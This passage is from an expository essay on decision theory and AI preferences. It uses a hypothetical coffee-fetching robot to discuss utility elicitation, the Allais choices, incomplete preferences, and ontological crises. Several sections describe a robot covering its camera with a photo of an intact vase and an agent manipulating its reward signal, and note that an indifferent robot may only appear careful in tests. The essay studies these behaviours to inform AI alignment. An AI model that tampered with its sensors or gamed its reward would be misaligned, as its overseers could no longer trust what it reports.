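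We can measure the robot's other beliefs from its preferences. If it goes left, it gets B (utility 0.7) if the vase is there and A (utility 1) if not. Suppose it is indifferent between going left and getting a slightly late coffee with the vase whole, which has a utility of 0.94. If b is the probability it assigns to the vase being on the left, then 0.7b + (1 − b) = 0.94, so b = 0.2.

Ramsey's method requires that for any two outcomes there is another exactly halfway between them. The four outcomes of the errand are too few, so the questioner would have to invent others, such as half a cup of coffee. The method also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Ramsey knew this was not strictly true of people, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it is false. Bradley defends him by arguing that every measurement relies on some theory,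 and that Ramsey was trying to measure belief, not to justify the theory. This seems right, but it means a successful measurement is not independent proof that the agent maximises anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) reports the common objection that believing the experimenter is almighty would change many of a person's other beliefs, including the ones the experimenter wants to measure. Restarting the robot before each question would not solve this, because each fresh copy would still have to believe the offer.

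Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) reaches a similar result from preferences between *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to each possible state of what the agent doesn't control, like a row in the corridor table of the first section. To find out which corridor the robot thinks more likely to contain the vase, we can offer it a choice between getting A if the vase is on the left and D if it is on the right, or the reverse. If it prefers the first offer, it thinks the left corridor more likely. This inference only works if the robot values A equally wherever the vase stands and its answer doesn't depend on which prizes we use. Savage made both requirements axioms. He also included the *sure-thing principle*, which is related to independence and says that an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which they have the same outcome. An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms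 has exactly one probability function, and a utility function fixed up to scale and shift.

This result requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. If one outcome is "broke the vase in the left corridor", the agent must consider an act that produces it even when the vase is in the right corridor. More detailed outcomes create more of these absurd acts, but Savage needs the detail because an outcome has to include everything that affects its value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later built a theory without such acts, but in his theory the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. So it takes strong assumptions to recover a single set of beliefs from choices.

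### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **L2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **L3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **L4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

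Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. In each pair, the riskier lottery pays $9 more on average. They reject the riskier lottery when the alternative is a certain $2,400, but accept it when they will probably get nothing whichever they choose.

No utility function fits both preferences. If L2 has a higher expected utility than L1, then

0.34U($2,400) > 0.33U($2,500) + 0.01U($0)

and if L3 has a higher expected utility than L4, the inequality runs the other way. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in each pair have the same prize. Independence requires us to ignore that column, and without it L1 is the same as L3 and L2 the same as L4.

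A machine could easily show the same pattern. If a designer gives a robot the rule "take a guaranteed $2,400 if there is one, and otherwise take the higher average payout", it will choose L2 and L3 every time.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the choices are mistaken, since the prize in the last column is the same whatever one picks. Broome replies that the table leaves something out, because getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may involve regret that getting nothing in L3 does not. The $0 in L1 is then a different and worse outcome, and the choices no longer violate independence. This is plausible for people who would feel regret. But if we may always add whatever feature makes the choices fit the theory, every pattern of choice will fit some utility function, and calling an AI an expected utility maximiser will not rule out any behaviour. We therefore need some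 independent reason to think that the agent cares about the added feature.

Other philosophers change the theory instead. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case r(p) = p. Suppose utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.2, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1 slightly less weight. L2 then scores 2,400 and L1 about 2,398, while L3 scores about 661 and L4 about 658, so both of the usual choices maximise risk-weighted expected utility.

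On Buchak's theory, an agent that violates independence can still have a utility for every outcome, but it doesn't maximise its average utility. The standard gamble would then give slightly wrong utilities. With the same r, a robot that is indifferent at p = 0.7 has a utility for B of 0.7^1.2, or about 0.65, rather than 0.7.

### An outcome worth no risk

Continuity fails if an agent refuses to accept any risk of some outcome, however small. Let E be the outcome in which the robot knocks someone down the stairs. We offer the robot either C for certain or a lottery that gives E with probability p and A otherwise. If E has a utility of −M, the robot should accept the lottery whenever p is below 0.6/(1 + M). When M is a million, this threshold is about one in 1.7 million. A larger M lowers the threshold but never takes it to zero, so no finite utility for E can represent the preferences of a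 robot that refuses the lottery at every p above zero.

Many people say they would refuse any gamble that risked their life for $10. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, although a car might kill them. They probably say they would refuse because M is very large and very small probabilities are hard to imagine. Likewise, a robot that travels down corridors with people in them accepts some small risk of E, regardless of what it says when asked.

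A robot could give absolute priority to avoiding E, just as the vase-first robot put the vase before the coffee. It would choose the option with the lowest probability of E and consider everything else only to break exact ties. Two routes rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the coffee would rarely affect its choice, and the robot would probably stay at its dock.

Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches nevertheless defend a *lexicographic* theory of this kind for catastrophic risks, to make the precautionary principle precise. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that it is too sensitive to trivial differences when harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Its defenders published a response in 2025, and the encyclopedia entry suggests that the theory may still be useful to decision-makers with limited information or computing power. An agent of this kind can have consistent preferences, but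 representing them takes a list of utilities in order of priority instead of a single number.

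## Indifference and missing preferences

The standard gamble assumes that a robot which prefers neither B nor the lottery ranks them equally. But the robot might not rank them at all, in which case the lottery's probability p does not measure B's utility. A single choice won't reveal the difference, since the robot has to pick something either way, but making one of the options slightly better or worse will.

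Indifference is the simpler case. If X ~ Y, the agent ranks each outcome at least as high as the other, so every utility function gives them the same number. If the agent's preferences are transitive, its indifference is too, so X ~ Y and Y ~ Z imply X ~ Z. Outcomes therefore fall into what economists call *indifference classes*, and a utility function needs one number for each class. The coffee-only robot has two classes, {A, B} and {C, D}. Allowing ties raises the number of possible rankings of four outcomes from 24 to 75.

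### Indifference is not caution

A robot that doesn't care about the vase may still break it to get something it does care about. Suppose the coffee-only robot also likes to be quick. An outcome with coffee is worth 1, minus 0.001 for every second the trip takes. Going around the vase takes 41 seconds and going straight through it takes 40. The totals are 0.959 and 0.960, so the robot breaks the vase to save one second. It would do the same to save a tenth of a second, because the vase adds nothing to either total. If an intact vase were worth 0.3 to the robot, it would accept a delay of up to five minutes to avoid breaking it.

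The indifferent robot may still look careful in tests. If both paths take exactly 40 seconds, its choice depends on how the software breaks ties, and a program that takes the first path on its list might spare the vase every time. Exact ties are probably rare outside tests, and any difference that affects the robot's utility will settle the choice. AI safety researchers have also tried to design agents that are indifferent to being shut down, which a later section covers.

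### The small-improvement test

For a robot that values both coffee and an intact vase, the only hard comparison is between B (coffee, vase broken) and C (no coffee, vase whole). Suppose the robot's designer never decided how to trade coffee off against the vase, and the robot has no preference between B and C.

The questioner can test whether the robot is indifferent between B and C by improving B slightly. Let B+ be the same as B except that the coffee is hotter, which the robot likes. If the robot values B and C equally, it must prefer B+ to C, because it prefers B+ to B. If it still has no preference between B+ and C, it has a *preferential gap* between B and C rather than being indifferent.

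The opposite result is less conclusive, because a robot that prefers B+ to C may have been indifferent between B and C, or it may have had a preference gap that the improvement was large enough to overcome. To distinguish the two, the questioner can try smaller improvements, make the coffee cooler, or improve C instead. An indifferent robot would form a preference after every one of these changes.

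The best-known example of such a gap comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagines a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values*). Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better. Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*. Raz and Chang apply it to how good the options are, but the version about preferences is older. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

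For the robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. The robot prefers neither B nor C to the other.
2. It prefers B+ to B.
3. It does not prefer B+ to C.
4. So it is not indifferent between B and C, and its preferences are incomplete.

The questioner can check the second premise directly. Objections usually target the other two, which both claim that a preference is absent.

Some philosophers reply that the person choosing a career does have a best option but doesn't know enough to identify it. Similarly, the robot might have a formula that ranks B and C but takes an hour to run, and might answer "no preference" if it has only a second. The questioner can test this by allowing more time and describing the outcomes more fully. However, ignorance explains the robot's answers only if the robot doesn't average over the possibilities. A robot unsure whether B is worth 0.4 or 0.7 could use the average,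 0.55, and if C were also worth 0.55, hotter coffee would decide the choice.

Another reply appeals to vagueness. Some people are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If the comparison between the two careers is one of them, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, but the small-improvement argument needs this to be false. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish false comparisons from indeterminate ones. Gustafsson (2013) also thinks the argument fails because some of the comparisons might be indeterminate, but he rejects Espinoza's way of showing it. John Broome goes further and argues that if "better than" is vague, values cannot be incommensurable. His argument depends on a "collapsing principle" to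 which several philosophers, including Gustafsson, have offered counterexamples.

A robot's program either returns "no preference" for B+ and C or it does not. It may be vague whether that output counts as a lack of preference, but the pattern of outputs still fits no single utility function.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks they can still be compared. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang finds it implausible that a small difference in creativity could make two artists impossible to compare. So Mozart should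 be comparable to Michelangelo as well.

Even if Chang is right about values, a particular agent may have no gaps in its preferences. According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two people could then have complete and opposite preferences about the careers without either making a mistake. Likewise, disagreement among reasonable people about coffee and vases doesn't show that a robot has a gap between them, so we have to test the robot to find out.

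### Ways to detect indifference

The simplest method is to let the agent answer "neither". That answer could mean that the agent values the two outcomes equally, that it cannot compare them, or that it would rather not make the effort. The questioner could offer "they are equal" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers, but would then have to trust the agent to tell the two apart.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, tied subjects' rewards to their answers. Subjects saw 50 menus of two to four options each, drawn from six pairs of gift cards worth £20 a pair, and could select as many options as they liked. At the end, a random draw picked one menu. Subjects who had selected everything on it received one of its options at random. The others could choose their reward, but lost some of their cash payment if they chose an option they had not selected earlier.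 Subjects with a favourite therefore risked missing out on it if they selected everything, while indifferent subjects could do so without harm.

When a menu had two options, the 138 subjects selected both about 16% of the time. Gerasimou calculated the fewest choices he would have to delete from each subject's record for the rest to fit a ranking that allows ties. That number was 15 or fewer for 100 of the subjects, and at least 25 for each of 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random. Of those 100 subjects, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking.

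These incentives distinguish indifference from a strict preference, but probably not from a missing preference. Someone who cannot compare two pairs of gift cards has no favourite to lose in the random draw, so they might also select both.

Letting people defer a choice may help distinguish indifference from a missing preference. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues allowed some subjects to defer at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option will do. A model with incomplete preferences explained these subjects' behaviour better than standard rational choice did. When they chose, they were generally more consistent than subjects who had to choose every time. But people can have other reasons to defer, such as disliking all the options or expecting to learn more about them.

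The questioner can also give C to the robot and offer to swap it for B plus a tiny bonus, then on another occasion give it B and offer C plus the bonus. An indifferent robot should accept both swaps, and a robot with a gap may refuse both. But an indifferent robot may also refuse if swapping takes effort or it doesn't notice the bonus, and a robot with a narrow gap may accept both.

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) measures the width of a gap in someone's preferences by comparing a gamble with guaranteed amounts of money. Suppose someone prefers the gamble to any amount below £4 and prefers any amount above £5 to the gamble, but has no preference in between. The gap is £1 wide, so adding a bonus of more than £1 to a guaranteed £4 would make them prefer the money. If their preferences were complete, the width would be zero, because they would be indifferent between the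 gamble and only one amount.

The same thing can happen in the standard gamble. Suppose the undecided robot prefers B to the lottery when p is below 0.4, prefers the lottery when p is above 0.7, and has no preference in between. The halving procedure would still produce a number, but that number would depend on how the robot happened to answer inside that range.

Karni and Vierø also define indifference using strict preferences alone. An agent is indifferent between two options if the things it prefers to one are exactly the things it prefers to the other. By this definition the undecided robot is not indifferent between B and C, because it prefers B+ to B but not to C. The questioner can test for indifference with any third option, not only an improved version of B.

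**Asking repeatedly.** A robot that picks B on some occasions and C on others seems to have no preference between them. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider three possible reasons for such variation. The agent may be indifferent, it may be unable to compare the options, or it may have a favourite but occasionally try something else. It could also be making mistakes or changing its tastes. Results for one pair cannot separate indifference from a gap, but results for three pairs sometimes can:

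| Choice | Indifferent robot | Robot with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| B or C | B half the time | B half the time |
| B+ or B | always B+ | always B+ |
| B+ or C | always B+ | B+ half the time |

The second column has the same structure as an example from Ok and Tserenjigmid. If that robot varied its choices only between outcomes it ranked equally, it would have to rank C equal to both B and B+, even though it ranks B+ above B. Eliaz and Ok (2006) had already argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness* that choices can reveal the difference between indifference and a missing preference. They were disputing a common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choices must be complete.

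The frequencies need careful interpretation. An indifferent robot might break ties in favour of C 99% of the time, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that an agent with a 99-to-1 record has a strict preference and sometimes errs. A program that always breaks ties the same way would appear to have a strict preference however often the questioner asked. And 50 choices of B in 100 trials are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so a weak tendency could easily go unnoticed. (A later section considers rates near 50% in language models.)

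### Differences too small to notice

An agent can also lack a preference because it cannot detect the difference between two outcomes. Luce (1956) studied this kind of indifference in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. In his example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, starting with one cube of sugar and adding a hundredth of a cube each time. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next but not between the first and the last, so this kind of indifference is not transitive.

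Suppose a robot likes hot coffee but prefers one cup to another only if it is more than 2 degrees hotter. It has no preference between cups at 60 and 61.5 degrees, or between cups at 61.5 and 63, but it prefers the cup at 63 to the one at 60. We can still describe the robot with a single function *u*, here the temperature, and a threshold δ, here 2 degrees:

X ≻ Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + δ

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet three conditions:

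- The agent never prefers an outcome to itself.
- If W ≻ X and Y ≻ Z, then W ≻ Z or Y ≻ X.
- If W ≻ X and X ≻ Y, then for every Z, either W ≻ Z or Z ≻ Y.

Luce called preferences of this kind a *semiorder*. The formula implies the last condition because if W is preferred to X and X to Y, then W's utility exceeds Y's by more than 2δ, so no Z can be within δ of both.

Luce called the relation between neighbouring cups indifference. The stricter definition requires any improvement to tip the choice, so under it the robot has a narrow gap between them. The small-improvement test can therefore give the same result for a robot with a threshold as for one that cannot weigh coffee against vases. For example, B has coffee at 60 degrees, B+ has coffee at 63, and the robot values C as much as it would value B with the coffee at 61.5. It will prefer B+ to B but have no preference between C and either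 of them.

The questioner can tell the cases apart by improving the coffee again. Let B++ be an outcome that the robot prefers to B+. By the last condition, a robot with a threshold must prefer B++ to C or prefer C to B. If it has no preference between C and any of B, B+ and B++, no function with a single threshold fits its answers.

Unlike a threshold, rounding makes indifference transitive. A robot that rounded every temperature to the nearest even number before comparing cups would treat 61.1 and 62.9 degrees as equal, because both round to 62. It would treat 60.9 and 61.1 as different, because 60.9 rounds to 60.

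### Several utility functions at once

An agent with many missing preferences needs a different model. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might be unable to rank some alternatives, and mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" without developing it. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed their theory without completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok then showed how to represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001).

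For the undecided robot, two functions are enough. One gives more weight to coffee and the other to the vase.

| | A | B+ | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coffee-leaning** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Vase-leaning** | 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

The robot ranks X at least as high as Y only if every function gives X at least as high an expected utility. It prefers X to Y if, in addition, at least one function gives X a strictly higher expected utility. It is indifferent if every function gives X and Y the same expected utility. Its preferences have a gap if some functions give X the higher expected utility and others give Y the higher one.

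Both functions rank A highest and D lowest, so the robot does too. They rank B and C differently. Hotter coffee raises B's value on both functions, so the robot prefers B+ to B, but the vase-leaning function still ranks B+ below C. The robot would prefer an improved B to C only if the improvement added more than 0.3 to B's value on that function. The standard gamble gives a range because the lottery matches B's value in the table at p = 0.7 on one function and at p = 0.4 on the other.

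The robot can still make many decisions, including some between the two routes from the previous section. The careful route gives A with probability 0.7 and C otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.82 on the coffee-leaning function and 0.91 on the vase-leaning one. The fast route gives B with some probability q and A otherwise, so its expected utilities are 1 − 0.3q and 1 − 0.6q respectively. The robot prefers the fast route if q is at most 0.15 and the careful route if q is at least 0.6. For values of q in between, including the earlier figure of 0.5, it has no preference.

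Dubra and colleagues proved that this kind of representation is quite general. They dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and slightly strengthened continuity. When the set of outcomes is finite, and in many infinite cases, an agent's preferences satisfy the resulting axioms exactly when a set of utility functions represents those preferences. The set is not unique. For example, adding a weighted average of its functions doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever all the functions rank X at least as high as Y, so does their average.

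The rule amounts to requiring a unanimous vote. In an earlier section, a majority vote among three considerations produced a cycle among x, y and z. Requiring unanimity removes the cycle because the three considerations do not all agree on any pair, so the agent's preferences are missing for all three pairs.

The same mathematics can describe vagueness. Each way of making "better than" precise gives a complete ranking, and X is definitely better than Y if X ranks above Y in every such ranking. The philosophical dispute about whether the robot has a gap in its preferences or a vague ranking may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to predict its answers.

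Gaps between actions can also come from incomplete beliefs, which Karni and Vierø treat separately from incomplete tastes. A robot that used only the coffee-leaning function would have no gap between B and C, and would prefer the fast route whenever q was below 0.6. But if it could say only that q was between 0.5 and 0.7, it might have no preference between the routes. More information about the vase's location could close this gap, but it would not help a robot that couldn't decide how much the vase was worth.

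Aumann looked for a single function, rather than a set, that gives X a higher value than Y whenever the agent prefers X, and equal values whenever it is indifferent between them. Aumann (1964) corrected one of his theorems, which was false as stated but holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as the robot's two functions do here. Their average has the required property and gives A, B+, B, C and D the values 1, 0.6, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.

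Dubra and colleagues point out that such a function contains less information than the preferences. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the robot was indifferent between B and C and preferred B+ to C. A designer could still program the robot to maximise the average whenever it had to choose. It would then never pick an outcome when it preferred another one on offer, but it would always pick B+ over C, so its choices would no longer reveal that a preference between those two was missing.

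## What a world state includes

So far the robot's outcomes have been A, B, C and D, and we can make definite predictions from a utility function over these four. For example, a robot that ranks A first will not break the vase if it can get the coffee without doing so. But the claim that a robot maximises a utility function does not by itself specify the outcomes, and if they can be anything, the claim is true of every robot.

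### A utility function for any behaviour

Let an outcome be a *history*, the whole sequence of world states and actions, rather than only the state at the end. Take any robot, however strange, and suppose we know what it would do in every situation. Then define

u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one the robot would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

The robot's behaviour produces a history with a utility of 1 whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1, and no other behaviour could score higher. If the robot sometimes acts at random, we assign a utility of 1 to every history it might produce. This works even for the circular robot, whose choices between A, B and C fit no utility function over those outcomes.

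AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with an agent being coherent, because the agent could rank that history above all others.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to criticise the argument that a sufficiently capable system will look like an expected utility maximiser and will therefore pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's objection in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system has goals just because its behaviour maximises a utility function. Shah doesn't formally define "goal-directed" behaviour, but roughly means behaviour that seems aimed at accomplishing something.

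A robot that just twitches is perfectly maximising a function that gives 1 to its actual twitches and 0 to everything else. If its battery dies on Tuesday, the function is constructed to give 1 to the history in which that happens. A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible is different, because it would have a reason to protect its motors and power supply.

The *Comment* accepts this argument but argues that it is incomplete, because a utility function is worth attributing to a system only if it predicts the system's behaviour more efficiently than a description of its mechanism does. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the world and then selects the twitch with the highest utility, and it predicts the robot just as well. For a chess program, the utility function is the more efficient way to predict behaviour. We could work out the program's next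 move from the source code by hand, but it is usually much quicker to ask what we would do if we were trying to win.

The same test applies to the careful robot. Suppose it faces 1,000 situations, each offering two routes that lead to different, known outcomes. A list of its choices takes 1,000 bits. Its ranking of the four outcomes takes five bits, because there are 24 strict rankings. The ranking and a map of where the routes lead together give all 1,000 choices. The map may be long, but the same map works for every robot in the office. The function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does is no shorter than the list of choices, because it has to contain that list.

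Shah replied that passing this test doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, and they need not worry that it will take over the world. His objection seems right if the test is about what a particular person finds convenient. It is weaker if the test is about the shortest program that predicts the system, since that program doesn't depend on the owner's expertise, and changing the programming language changes its length by at most a fixed amount. However, there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Shah also considered the reply compatible with his own view, because he wanted people to base arguments about AI risk on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation.

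### Four kinds of outcome

A utility function can also be more informative if we restrict what it depends on. Suppose the robot has promised someone a coffee by ten o'clock. It can fill a cup at the machine or take one from a colleague's desk. It can also tape a photograph of an intact vase over its own camera.

**Final states.** If only the state at the end of the errand matters, the robot is indifferent between any two histories that end in the same state. It may prefer that its colleague has coffee, but if someone has refilled the colleague's cup by then, taking the colleague's coffee was as good as using the machine. A broken promise matters only if it leaves a trace, such as a disappointed person. We could include a complete log of the past in the final state, but then preferences over final states would be preferences over histories. A robot that runs for years also has no obvious final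 state.

A utility function over histories can give weight to the promise, the theft and the photograph even if they leave no trace, which is why many people find histories the natural choice. But without further limits, such functions also allow the construction above.

**Observations.** A robot might instead care only about its sensor readings. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. If our robot values images of an intact vase, it will tape the photograph over its camera whenever that is easier than steering around the vase. It may know that the vase is in pieces, but only the images affect its utility. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in its environment,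 and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

**Descriptions.** The questioner in the earlier sections offered descriptions such as "no coffee, vase whole", which leave almost everything else unspecified. A robot with preferences between descriptions can care about anything they mention. But its answers also depend on what it assumes about the details they omit, and it may value two descriptions of the same state differently, as people did with the two versions of the Paris weekend.

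| Utility depends on | Coffee taken from a desk | Vase broken, photograph over camera | What the robot would never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final states** | Matters if the final state shows it | As bad as any broken vase | Give up anything to reach the same final state more honestly |
| **Histories** | Can matter | Can matter | Nothing is ruled out |
| **Observations** | Matters if the sensors register it | As good as a whole vase | Give up anything to change what it will never perceive |
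| **Descriptions** | Matters if mentioned | Matters if mentioned | Depends on how it fills in the rest |

Suppose the robot walks an extra corridor to use the machine, although taking the colleague's cup would have led to the same final state. This is evidence against a utility function over final states, but not against one over histories. To test whether the robot has a utility function over histories, we need to limit which differences between histories can affect utility.

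### Broome's rule

John Broome proposes such a limit, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to have a preference between them. This is stricter than Joyce's test from the first section, which requires a description to mention whatever the agent actually cares about.

The rule can explain away some apparent cycles. Suppose the robot makes three choices:

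- When the coffee pot is full, it brings tea rather than coffee, because the tea tray is easier to carry.
- When the pot is empty, it brings nothing rather than tea, because this saves a trip.
- When the pot is full and there is no tea, it brings coffee rather than nothing.

If we record these as preferences between coffee, tea and nothing, they form a cycle. But suppose the robot has promised not to come back empty-handed while there is coffee in the pot. Bringing nothing then breaks a promise in the third case but not in the second. Caring about that difference is rational, so Broome's rule allows us to treat bringing nothing as a different outcome in each case. The robot then ranks nothing with the promise unbroken first, followed by tea, coffee, and nothing with the promise broken, and there is no cycle.

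In practice the pot is either full or empty, so the robot never chooses between the two ways of bringing nothing. Its behaviour therefore can't directly confirm how it ranks them, but someone can still ask about the ranking.

The same move would rescue the circular robot if there were no restriction on it. We could distinguish "A when the alternative was C" from "A when the alternative was B", and do the same for B and C. No outcome would then appear in more than one choice, so there could be no cycle. Broome's rule blocks this, because coffee and a whole vase are no better for having been chosen over one alternative instead of another. The robot should be indifferent between the two versions of A, so they are one outcome and the cycle is real. (The next section covers whether anyone could exploit it with a money pump.)

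The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this way of defining utility, which he attributes to Broome and Gustafsson. Suppose someone prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference between them, so she chooses x and would pay to get it. On Broome's view, her utility function must give x and y the same value, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz thinks she is instead doing exactly what she should given her desires, even if the desires themselves are irrational.

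Schwarz's objection is especially relevant to machines. The robot in the first section learned to want the left corridor regardless of what it found there, a preference most people would call pointless. An observer who treated the two corridors as the same because nobody could rationally care about the difference would predict this robot badly. Broome's rule seems better suited to judging whether an agent is rational. For predicting an AI system, it is probably safer to allow any distinction that makes the whole account of the system's behaviour shorter or more accurate.

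### When the robot's picture of the world changes

Even a well-chosen set of outcomes may become inadequate as the agent learns more. Suppose the careful robot sorts every drink into coffee or not coffee, and then learns about decaf. Its utility function doesn't specify whether a cup of decaf next to a whole vase counts as A or C, because the robot had no category for decaf when its designer wrote the function.

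De Blanc calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* is the model of its environment that it uses to predict what its actions will do. If its utility function refers to things in that model, switching to a better model may leave the function undefined. He imagines an agent that understands classical physics and is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer specified in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, it may no longer represent atoms as clearly defined objects.

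Utilities over observations avoid the crisis because the possible sensor readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that approach and instead translates the old utility function, using a map φ from each state in the new model to probabilities over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

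His example is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of moving left there, and translate the result back, it should be close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the best maps from random starting points.

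The best of ten runs matched the left end of the new corridor to the left end of the old one, and the right end to the right end. It matched the second and fourth cells of the new corridor to the second and third of the old one, and the new middle cell to each of the old middle cells with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell. If its old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

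This answer is intuitive, but the case is easy because the two corridors have almost the same structure. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't obviously help with decaf, because two models can make the same predictions about every drink without specifying which drinks the designer wanted.

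### Valuing events instead of worlds

One way to avoid redefining the outcomes with every change in physics is to stop defining utility over complete worlds. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues for this while keeping most of expected utility theory. He criticises a view he calls *reductive utility*, which makes three claims:

- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
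- A rational agent's preferences are a function from such worlds to numbers.
- This function is computable, so a program that reads a description of the world can calculate its value as accurately as we like.

On this view, a robot that cares about vases needs a utility function that can identify vases from a list of particle positions. The requirement that the function be computable also excludes some preferences that look simple. Suppose a world is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as an endless string of zeros, with a 1 on the day of the press if there is one. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then output 10. But if the agent never presses the button, the program keeps reading zeros forever and never outputs −10.

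Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the *Jeffrey–Bolker* framework, an agent gives probabilities and utilities to *events*, such as "the coffee arrives". Utilities of events have to fit together in a particular way, which the textbook chapter *Risk* calls Jeffrey's axiom. If X and Y cannot both happen,

U(X or Y) = U(X) · P(X given X or Y) + U(Y) · P(Y given X or Y).

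For the coffee-first robot, U(A) = 1 and U(B) = 0.7. If it thinks the vase will survive 80% of successful trips, then "the coffee arrives" has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. We can divide A further, into hot and lukewarm coffee, and then divide each of those. The axiom applies at every step, and we never need a complete description of a world.

Actions are also events, so going left amounts to making "A or B" true. If the robot's choice doesn't affect where the vase is, the probability of B given that the robot goes left is the probability that the vase is on the left. *Risk* uses this reasoning to show that, under Jeffrey's axiom, the utility of an act equals its expected utility.

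An agent of this kind can handle the button without evaluating any infinite string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two days it falls to 1/5. The expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Pressing now has a utility of 10, so the agent presses immediately.

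Demski prefers a version of this approach based on *logical induction*, a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should update its beliefs about mathematical facts. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it eventually. Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem.

A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem, but thought that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language describes the events and how observations change the events' utilities. The reviewer also argued that solving the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions, because a rival theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them, although it has problems of its own.

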